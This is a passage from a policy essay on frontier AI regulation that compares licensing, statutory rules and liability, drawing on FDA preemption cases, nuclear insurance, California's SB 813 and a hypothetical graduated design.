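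Congress could avoid most of this problem by drafting the statute explicitly. It would have to state that the agency can forbid unlicensed training, internal use and release, and define the models covered. It could also let the agency change the definition within set limits, because *Loper Bright* left Congress free to delegate. Tech Policy Press' *The End of Chevron Deference Risks Stifling AI Regulation* warns that judges may otherwise decide what loose terms such as "foundation models" cover. *Loper Bright* may also matter less than many people expected, because the Supreme Court had not used *Chevron* to decide a case since 2016, according to Hyperdimensional's *What Overruling Chevron Means for AI*.

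It is still unclear how much detail the statute needs, because a broad grant of power invites lawsuits and a precise one goes out of date. Mark and Scher think Congress need not list every policy, as long as the statute clearly covers each one.

Updating a rule also takes time. White House review of a draft can last 90 days, public comment often takes 60, and review of the final version can take another 90. Those steps total 240 days, not counting the time to write the rule and answer the comments. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, it will halve in that time. Congress could exempt the agency from White House review or set a shorter deadline, but the agency would still need evidence for its decision, because courts can strike down a rule they find "arbitrary" or "capricious".

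Judges don't need a grant of power from Congress to develop negligence law, so neither doctrine applies to liability. But liability law changes only when suitable cases reach a judgment.

### How long a capability stays scarce

Licensing American developers keeps a capability scarce only until somebody outside the licensing regime publishes a model that has it. Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. Nearly all the leading Chinese models have open weights. In October 2025, Epoch estimated that open-weight models from any country trailed the frontier by about three months on average.

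Suppose Larkfield finishes a model in January that is unusually good at finding software flaws. With a seven-month lag, anyone could download an equivalent in August. If a license review lasted until April, Larkfield could sell its monitored version for four months before an unmonitored one appeared. With a three-month lag, both would come out in April, and the review would have delayed only the version with safeguards.

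These are averages of general capability, so a particular dangerous skill could spread faster or slower. Licensing might also lengthen the lag, because foreign developers could not distill a model still under review and American companies would need permission to publish weights. Still, a few months is enough time to fix known software flaws but not to build a vaccine factory, and it is much less than the few years that Narayanan and Kapoor allowed.

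The lag before free models catch up starts again with each new capability, so a licensing agency could always control the newest few months of progress. But it might lose political support, because each time a free foreign model matched one the agency was still reviewing, American companies would have a good argument for abolishing the review.

Statutory rules for developers have the same weakness. So do export controls, because US export law generally doesn't cover software already published without restrictions, as LawAI notes. Liability holds up better in one respect, because a domestic hospital or bank that carelessly used a foreign open-weight model could still be sued, even if the model's developer couldn't be.

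### Moving abroad

A developer could also leave the jurisdiction. In May 2023, a week after asking the Senate to adopt licensing, Sam Altman said that OpenAI might stop operating in Europe if it could not comply with the EU's AI law. Two days later he said it had no plans to leave.

Moving abroad would help a company avoid some licenses more than others. A development license applies where the training happens, so a company could escape it by training in another country, though that would be expensive and the United States could refuse to export the chips. A deployment license can apply to anyone who sells to Americans, wherever the model comes from. The EU's AI Act already covers foreign providers in this way if they put models on the European market. To avoid a deployment license, a company would have to give up its American customers, which few could afford.

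If several countries required licenses, a developer might need many separate approvals for the same model. Mutual recognition, in which each country accepts the others' decisions, would save time and reduce the advantage of moving to another country. But it can also encourage developers to apply to the most lenient regulator. Similarly, shipowners often register their vessels in countries such as Panama and Liberia, partly for lower costs and lighter rules, and ports have responded by inspecting foreign ships themselves.

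Regulators in other industries accept only some of each other's work. The United States and the EU accept each other's inspections of drug factories but approve drugs separately. European regulators had relied heavily on the FAA's certification of the Boeing 737 MAX. After the two crashes, they did their own review and cleared the aircraft about two months later than the FAA did. AI regulators could similarly share test results and security inspections while each kept the final decision on release.

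### Reviews, sunset clauses and fees

Weil, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report*, describe updating as perhaps the most important element of an AI policy. They note that the final version of SB 1047 could update its scope only for inflation. They recommend reviews at fixed intervals by a named body with enough expertise and data. To stop that body from extending its own power, a purpose clause could limit updates to, for example, the most advanced models or those that substantially increase a specified risk. The law could also release a model from some duties after months of use without trouble.

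A sunset clause goes further by ending a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. The June 2026 draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act had a sunset clause that would have ended its audit and transparency duties, and its freeze on state laws, after three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

Sunset clauses force Congress to look at the evidence, but they also make deadlock favor a law's opponents. Forty-one senators, normally enough to block a repeal, can instead end the law by blocking its renewal. Federal security rules for high-risk chemical plants expired in July 2023 after one senator objected to a quick vote on an extension that the House had passed 409 to 1. A scheduled review without automatic expiry avoids that danger, though Congress can more easily ignore a review.

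Fees from applicants make an agency less dependent on the annual budget. Drug companies have paid the FDA for reviews since 1992, and they have generally supported the fees because the money pays for faster decisions. But the FDA's power to charge the fees expires every five years, so the companies can regularly bargain over how the agency works. A permanent fee would remove that leverage and would also make a licensing agency harder to abolish if it is no longer needed.

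### Licensing after the danger has passed

A licensing regime could last too long. Researchers might find reliable defenses against AI-enabled attacks, or several years of testing might show that models above the threshold are harmless. Even then, the agency's staff would have jobs to protect, and licensed companies would benefit from keeping others out.

American airlines worked under such a system for forty years. From 1938 the Civil Aeronautics Board decided which airlines could fly between states, on which routes and at what fares. Between 1950 and 1974 it received 79 applications from companies that wanted to start scheduled domestic service and granted none. Congress deregulated the industry in 1978 and closed the board at the end of 1984. The FAA continued to certify the safety of aircraft under a separate system.

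## How can licensing, rules and liability be combined?

The FAA certifies every airliner, but families of people killed in a crash can still sue the manufacturer. Congress could choose the same arrangement for AI, or it could bar lawsuits against developers that hold a license or comply with a rule.

If people can sue over a model that the regulator approved, a jury may penalize the developer for the approved design. Barring such suits may leave someone injured by the model without compensation, and it gives the developer less reason to do more than the regulator requires. The Supreme Court has allowed such a suit in one case and barred it in another, both involving products the FDA had approved.

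### A catheter and an injection

In 1996 a doctor used a balloon catheter made by Medtronic to widen Charles Riegel's blocked artery. The label advised against using it in arteries like his and set a pressure limit of eight atmospheres. The doctor inflated the catheter to ten, and it burst. Riegel needed emergency bypass surgery. He and his wife sued Medtronic under New York law over the catheter's design, labeling and manufacture.

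Medtronic relied on a clause in a 1976 federal law, under which a state's safety requirements for a medical device cannot be "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. In *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc.* (2008), the U.S. Supreme Court first found that the FDA had set requirements for this catheter, because it had gone through premarket approval, a review that takes 1,200 hours on average. After approval, Medtronic could not make changes that affected safety without the FDA's permission. The court then held that a negligence suit imposes a state "requirement", because a verdict against a company means that it broke a duty under state law. The justices therefore ruled, eight to one, that the clause barred the Riegels' claims.

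Patients can still sue a manufacturer that broke the FDA's rules, because state law then adds no requirements to the federal ones. An earlier case also allowed suits over devices that reach the market through a lighter review, as "substantially equivalent" to an older device. In 2005 the FDA let 3,148 devices through that way and gave full approval to 32.

Diana Levine, a professional musician, went to a Vermont clinic in 2000 with a migraine. A physician assistant injected Phenergan, an antinausea drug made by Wyeth, directly into her vein, and some of it entered an artery. She developed gangrene, and doctors amputated her forearm. The FDA-approved label mentioned gangrene but didn't specifically warn against direct injection, even though using a drip instead almost eliminates the danger. A jury awarded her $7.4 million.

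In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), six of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices let the verdict against Wyeth stand. Congress had never passed a preemption clause for prescription drugs, so Wyeth had to show that state law conflicted with federal law. It argued that it could not have strengthened the drug's warning without breaking FDA rules. But a regulation allows a manufacturer to add a stronger warning at once and seek approval afterward, and at least 20 earlier amputations gave Wyeth grounds to do so. Wyeth could still have won with "clear evidence" that the FDA would have rejected the new warning, but it had none.

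### What an AI statute would have to say

The outcomes depended on the wording of the statutes and on whether the manufacturer could make its product safer without the FDA's permission. The second factor decided a 2011 case, in which the Court barred similar claims against makers of generic drugs because they have to copy the brand-name label. The thoroughness of the FDA's review doesn't explain the different outcomes, since new drugs also go through a demanding review.

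A preemption clause has become more valuable to manufacturers since June 2026, when the US Supreme Court held 7–2 that federal approval of a pesticide label bars state claims that the label should have warned of cancer (Hjelmaas, *SCOTUS Rules FIFRA Preempts State Failure-to-Warn Claims for Roundup Cancer Warnings*). The law firm Dechert expects the reasoning to apply to other products with similar clauses, such as cosmetics and over-the-counter drugs.

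A frontier AI statute should therefore answer these questions explicitly:

- Does a license block lawsuits, and if so, only those about the model's design or also those about testing and security?
- Can victims still sue a developer that broke the conditions of its license?
- Can the developer strengthen a safeguard first and tell the regulator afterward?
- Who compensates people who can no longer sue?

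Legislators could easily overlook the third question. If Larkfield needed approval for every change to its filters, criminals could exploit a flaw while the regulator considered the request, and Larkfield could tell a court that the law had stopped it from fixing the flaw.

Justice Antonin Scalia argued in the *Riegel* majority opinion that a jury sees the person a design injured but not the patients it helped. A jury in an AI case could likewise see a fraud victim but not the millions of satisfied users. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg replied in her dissent that Congress had passed the 1976 law after the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device linked to at least 16 deaths. She doubted that Congress, in a law meant to protect patients, also intended to take away their right to compensation. She quoted a former FDA chief counsel, who wrote that even the most thorough regulation may miss a danger.

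The chief counsel's point is stronger for AI than for catheters because evaluations of frontier models are still unreliable. Until those evaluations improve, a license is a poor reason to block lawsuits.

### How nuclear power pays for accidents

Nuclear companies in the US need licenses and can still be sued, and the law limits only how much the industry has to pay in damages. In 1984 the US Supreme Court held that federal safety regulation did not protect a nuclear company from punitive damages under state law after plutonium contaminated one of its employees, Karen Silkwood.

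To hold a license, the operator of a large power reactor must also show that it can pay for an accident. The Price-Anderson Act requires two layers of coverage. Since 2024 each site has had to carry $500 million of private insurance. If claims exceed that, every operator in the country contributes up to about $166 million per reactor, with annual payments capped at about $25 million per reactor. With about 95 reactors, the second layer is worth nearly $16 billion. The industry owes nothing beyond that. Congress has promised to do what is necessary to compensate any remaining victims, but it hasn't set aside any money.

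After the worst accidents, operators also cannot avoid liability by showing that they were careful. Insurers paid about $71 million for the Three Mile Island accident, including legal costs, and no accident has yet required money from the second layer. In 2024 Congress extended the system to 2065.

Critics call the cap a subsidy, because operators don't pay to insure the risk above it. The economists Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell valued this subsidy at about $22 million a year per reactor in 1990. Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes corrected the calculation in 1998 and got $2.3 million, and the Congressional Budget Office estimated about $600,000 in 2008. The estimates differ so much because they depend on the chance of a disaster too rare to measure. The industry replies that operators fund both layers themselves and that taxpayers have never paid a claim for an accident at a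 commercial reactor.

Bankruptcy would limit what a nuclear operator pays even if the Price-Anderson Act did not. An operator worth $5 billion could not pay $16 billion alone, so the shared fund gives victims more than an unlimited claim against one company would. Japanese law sets no cap, but the government had to finance compensation after the 2011 Fukushima disaster because the operator couldn't afford it. In 2016 officials put the total cost of the disaster, including cleanup, at about $190 billion.

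A shared fund also gives each company a reason to care about its rivals' safety. American nuclear operators have inspected one another's plants since 1979 through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. AI developers that had to pay for each other's disasters would have a similar reason to share reports of near misses. But there are far fewer AI developers than nuclear operators to share the payments. The hypothetical $50 billion developer needed $150 billion of extra cover before its precaution was worth the cost. If eight companies shared that, each would owe nearly $19 billion, which might ruin the smaller ones. Foreign developers of open-weight models would probably contribute nothing.

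### Protection in exchange for certification

Under Ball's proposal, a government commission would license private organizations that write safety standards. A developer could choose to join one and undergo a yearly audit. In return, nobody could sue the developer for harm that other people caused by misusing its models. The developer would lose this protection if it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or if the organization withdrew its certificate. People could still sue over the developer's own accidents, such as a model escaping during a test. Ball also suggests the protection could weaken or end above a certain level of harm, such as $500 million in property damage.

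He argues that the law doesn't make a telephone company compensate people whom callers defraud, and that AI will be as basic to the economy as telephone service. He also worries that victims will sue the richest company involved instead of the one most at fault. Lawsuits are also an expensive way to compensate people, since only about half the money awarded reaches the victims, compared with an estimated 85% under the federal program for vaccine injuries.

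The telephone comparison is imperfect because a telephone only carries the caller's words, while an AI model may write the fraudulent message itself. Unlike the vaccine program, Ball's proposal has no fund for people who lose the right to sue. Under the proposal, the retired teacher could sue the thief if she could find him, but she could not sue the developer.

Weil makes a more general objection to relying on approval. Once a company has met the requirements, it has little reason to exceed them, whereas liability keeps rewarding any precaution that prevents more harm than it costs. Suppose a certified developer could add a safeguard that costs $5 million and prevents $20 million of expected harm from misuse. If *s* is the share of that harm the developer expects to pay for, it adds the safeguard when

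*s* × $20 million > $5 million

so *s* must be above 25%. Full protection from lawsuits makes *s* zero, and the developer leaves the safeguard out unless the private organization requires it. A weaker form of protection, which made victims' cases harder without blocking them, might leave *s* high enough.

The offer of protection is most attractive to a rich developer with a widely used model. A small company that couldn't pay a large judgment has much less to gain and may not join, even though damages are also least likely to deter it. Ball wants several private organizations to compete, but developers could then look for the most lenient one. As a safeguard, he would let the commission revoke a careless organization's license, which would end protection for every developer that organization had certified. The commission might hesitate to do this if the organization had certified half the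 industry.

### What remains of California's version

California considered a similar exchange in SB 813. Fathom, where Ball was a fellow when he wrote his paper, sponsored the bill. An early version, in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have let the attorney general authorize private bodies to certify AI models. If a certified model injured someone, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. A victim suing for negligence already has to prove carelessness, so the presumption would have mattered mainly in close cases, by making the certificate count as good evidence of care.

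Legislators dropped the presumption, and the law that Governor Newsom signed on September 9, 2026, contains no liability protection. Under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an audit that follows the law's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. The judge in Diana Levine's trial against Wyeth gave the jury much the same instruction about FDA compliance, and Wyeth lost.

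The audits are voluntary, and the law states that nobody needs one to develop or deploy AI in California. The state's Government Operations Agency has until January 1, 2028 to decide how an auditor can qualify as an "independent verification organization". A developer may pay its auditor, but the payment can't depend on the result. The bill's author, Sen. Jerry McNerney, calls the framework voluntary and flexible in his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state register of AI auditors, according to CIO Dive.

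An earlier draft of SB 813 would have created a seven-member commission to write safety standards, but the final law has no commission. The California Chamber of Commerce had objected that seven people could not know enough about every industry that uses AI, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). In a letter quoted by the committee, business groups called the existing supply of AI auditing "virtually non-existent". The groups were opposing AB 1405, but if they are right, SB 813 may be most useful outside California, because Illinois will require audits from 2028 and developers there will need qualified auditors.

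### Registration, competing regulators and insurance

In 2023, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly proposed a national registry of large AI models. Developers would give the government confidential information about each model, and only registered models could lawfully operate. Officials would learn which models exist before deciding what to regulate. A registry needs fewer experts than a licensing agency, though officials could gradually turn it into one by adding conditions for registration.

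Hadfield has also proposed "regulatory markets" with Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. The government would set the results it wanted, such as a maximum accident rate, and license private regulators to achieve them. Each AI company would have to hire one. Ball's system is similar, but Hadfield and Clark's would be compulsory, so it wouldn't need to offer companies protection from lawsuits to persuade them to join.

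Government oversight of private regulators works best when the government can measure the results. Officials could compare the crash rates of self-driving cars under different regulators and drop the regulators with the worst rates. But they couldn't rank regulators by how well each prevented engineered pandemics, because even under careless regulators there would probably be none for years.

A licensing agency could also require insurance, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does. An insurer examining a developer would have its own money at stake, whereas an auditor risks only future fees. The agency could share its inspection reports with insurers so that safer developers paid lower premiums. Insurance doesn't fit well with Ball's proposal, because if nobody can sue a developer for misuse, its insurer has no misuse claims to pay and no reason to examine the safeguards against misuse.

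### A graduated design

The following design is an illustration. Nobody has proposed it in this form, and its thresholds are invented.

| Layer | Who is covered | What it requires | Who can stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | Every developer training a model above 10^26 FLOP | Details of the company, its data centers and its planned training runs | Nobody |
| Audited rules | Registered developers that spend over $500 million a year on AI, which is probably most of them | Minimum safety and security standards, incident reports and a yearly audit | A regulator, after finding a breach |
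| License | Models that reach a stated danger level, or that the developer expects to reach it | Approval before further training and before release, and insurance | The regulator, in advance |
| Liability | Everyone | Compensation for harm | A court, usually afterward |

Suppose a model reaches the danger level when it can solve 60% of a fixed set of hacking exercises without human help. Larkfield registers its training run and forecasts that the finished model will solve 55%, so it can start without a license. At the halfway checkpoint, the auditor runs the exercises and the model solves 70%. Larkfield must pause until the regulator approves the security of its data center.

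When training ends, the regulator has 60 days to decide on the release. It approves the release on condition that Larkfield monitors the model's use, checks the identity of customers who want the hacking tools, and carries $5 billion of insurance. A month after the release, a researcher finds a way around the filter. Larkfield strengthens the filter that day and informs the regulator afterward.

A hospital sues because a gang had used the same method to shut down its computers before the fix. The jury may consider the license, but it doesn't settle the case. If Larkfield had switched off the required monitoring, that breach would be strong evidence of negligence. The hospital might argue instead that the model should have refused all questions about computer security. The statute could bar that argument if the regulator had considered such a filter and rejected it because defenders need the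 answers. Such a rule borrows the "clear evidence" exception from *Wyeth* and answers Scalia's objection without blocking every suit over a licensed model.

The design saves most of the cost of licensing every large model. At the earlier invented cost of $5.05 billion per three-month review, licensing all roughly 17 new models expected above 10^26 FLOP in 2026 would cost about $86 billion. If only three of them reached the danger level, the design would cost about $15 billion.

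### Where the layers help and hinder each other

Registration gives auditors and inspectors a list of companies to check. Audits make it harder for a developer to avoid the license by running weak tests, since the auditor chooses how to run the tests. License conditions also help injured people, because a court can compare what the developer did with what it promised the regulator. Lawsuits can help regulators in turn, since a plaintiff's lawyers can demand internal emails that no inspector thought to request.

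Lawsuits can undermine incident reporting, because a developer that expects its reports to end up in court has a reason to write vague ones or to avoid looking for problems. Aviation addresses this by protecting some information. Pilots can report near misses to a confidential system run by NASA, and the FAA generally doesn't penalize them for an unintentional violation they report promptly. Federal law also keeps accident investigators' conclusions out of lawsuits for damages, although victims can use the underlying facts. An AI law could protect incident reports in the same way and still let the hospital prove what happened from Larkfield's own records.

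If developers must carry insurance, insurers could block a model that the regulator had approved by refusing to cover it. The government could sell the cover itself, but it would have to price a risk that private insurers had refused, and too low a price would subsidize developers, much as critics say the Price-Anderson Act subsidizes nuclear operators.

The danger level is the weakest part of the design. Developers will train their models with it in mind, and hacking exercises are a poor measure of whether a model can help design a pathogen. A model that solved 59% of the exercises could be more dangerous than one that solved 61%, yet it would be released to the public without approval. The audited rules and the threat of lawsuits would still apply to it, so legislators should not drop either in exchange for a license.
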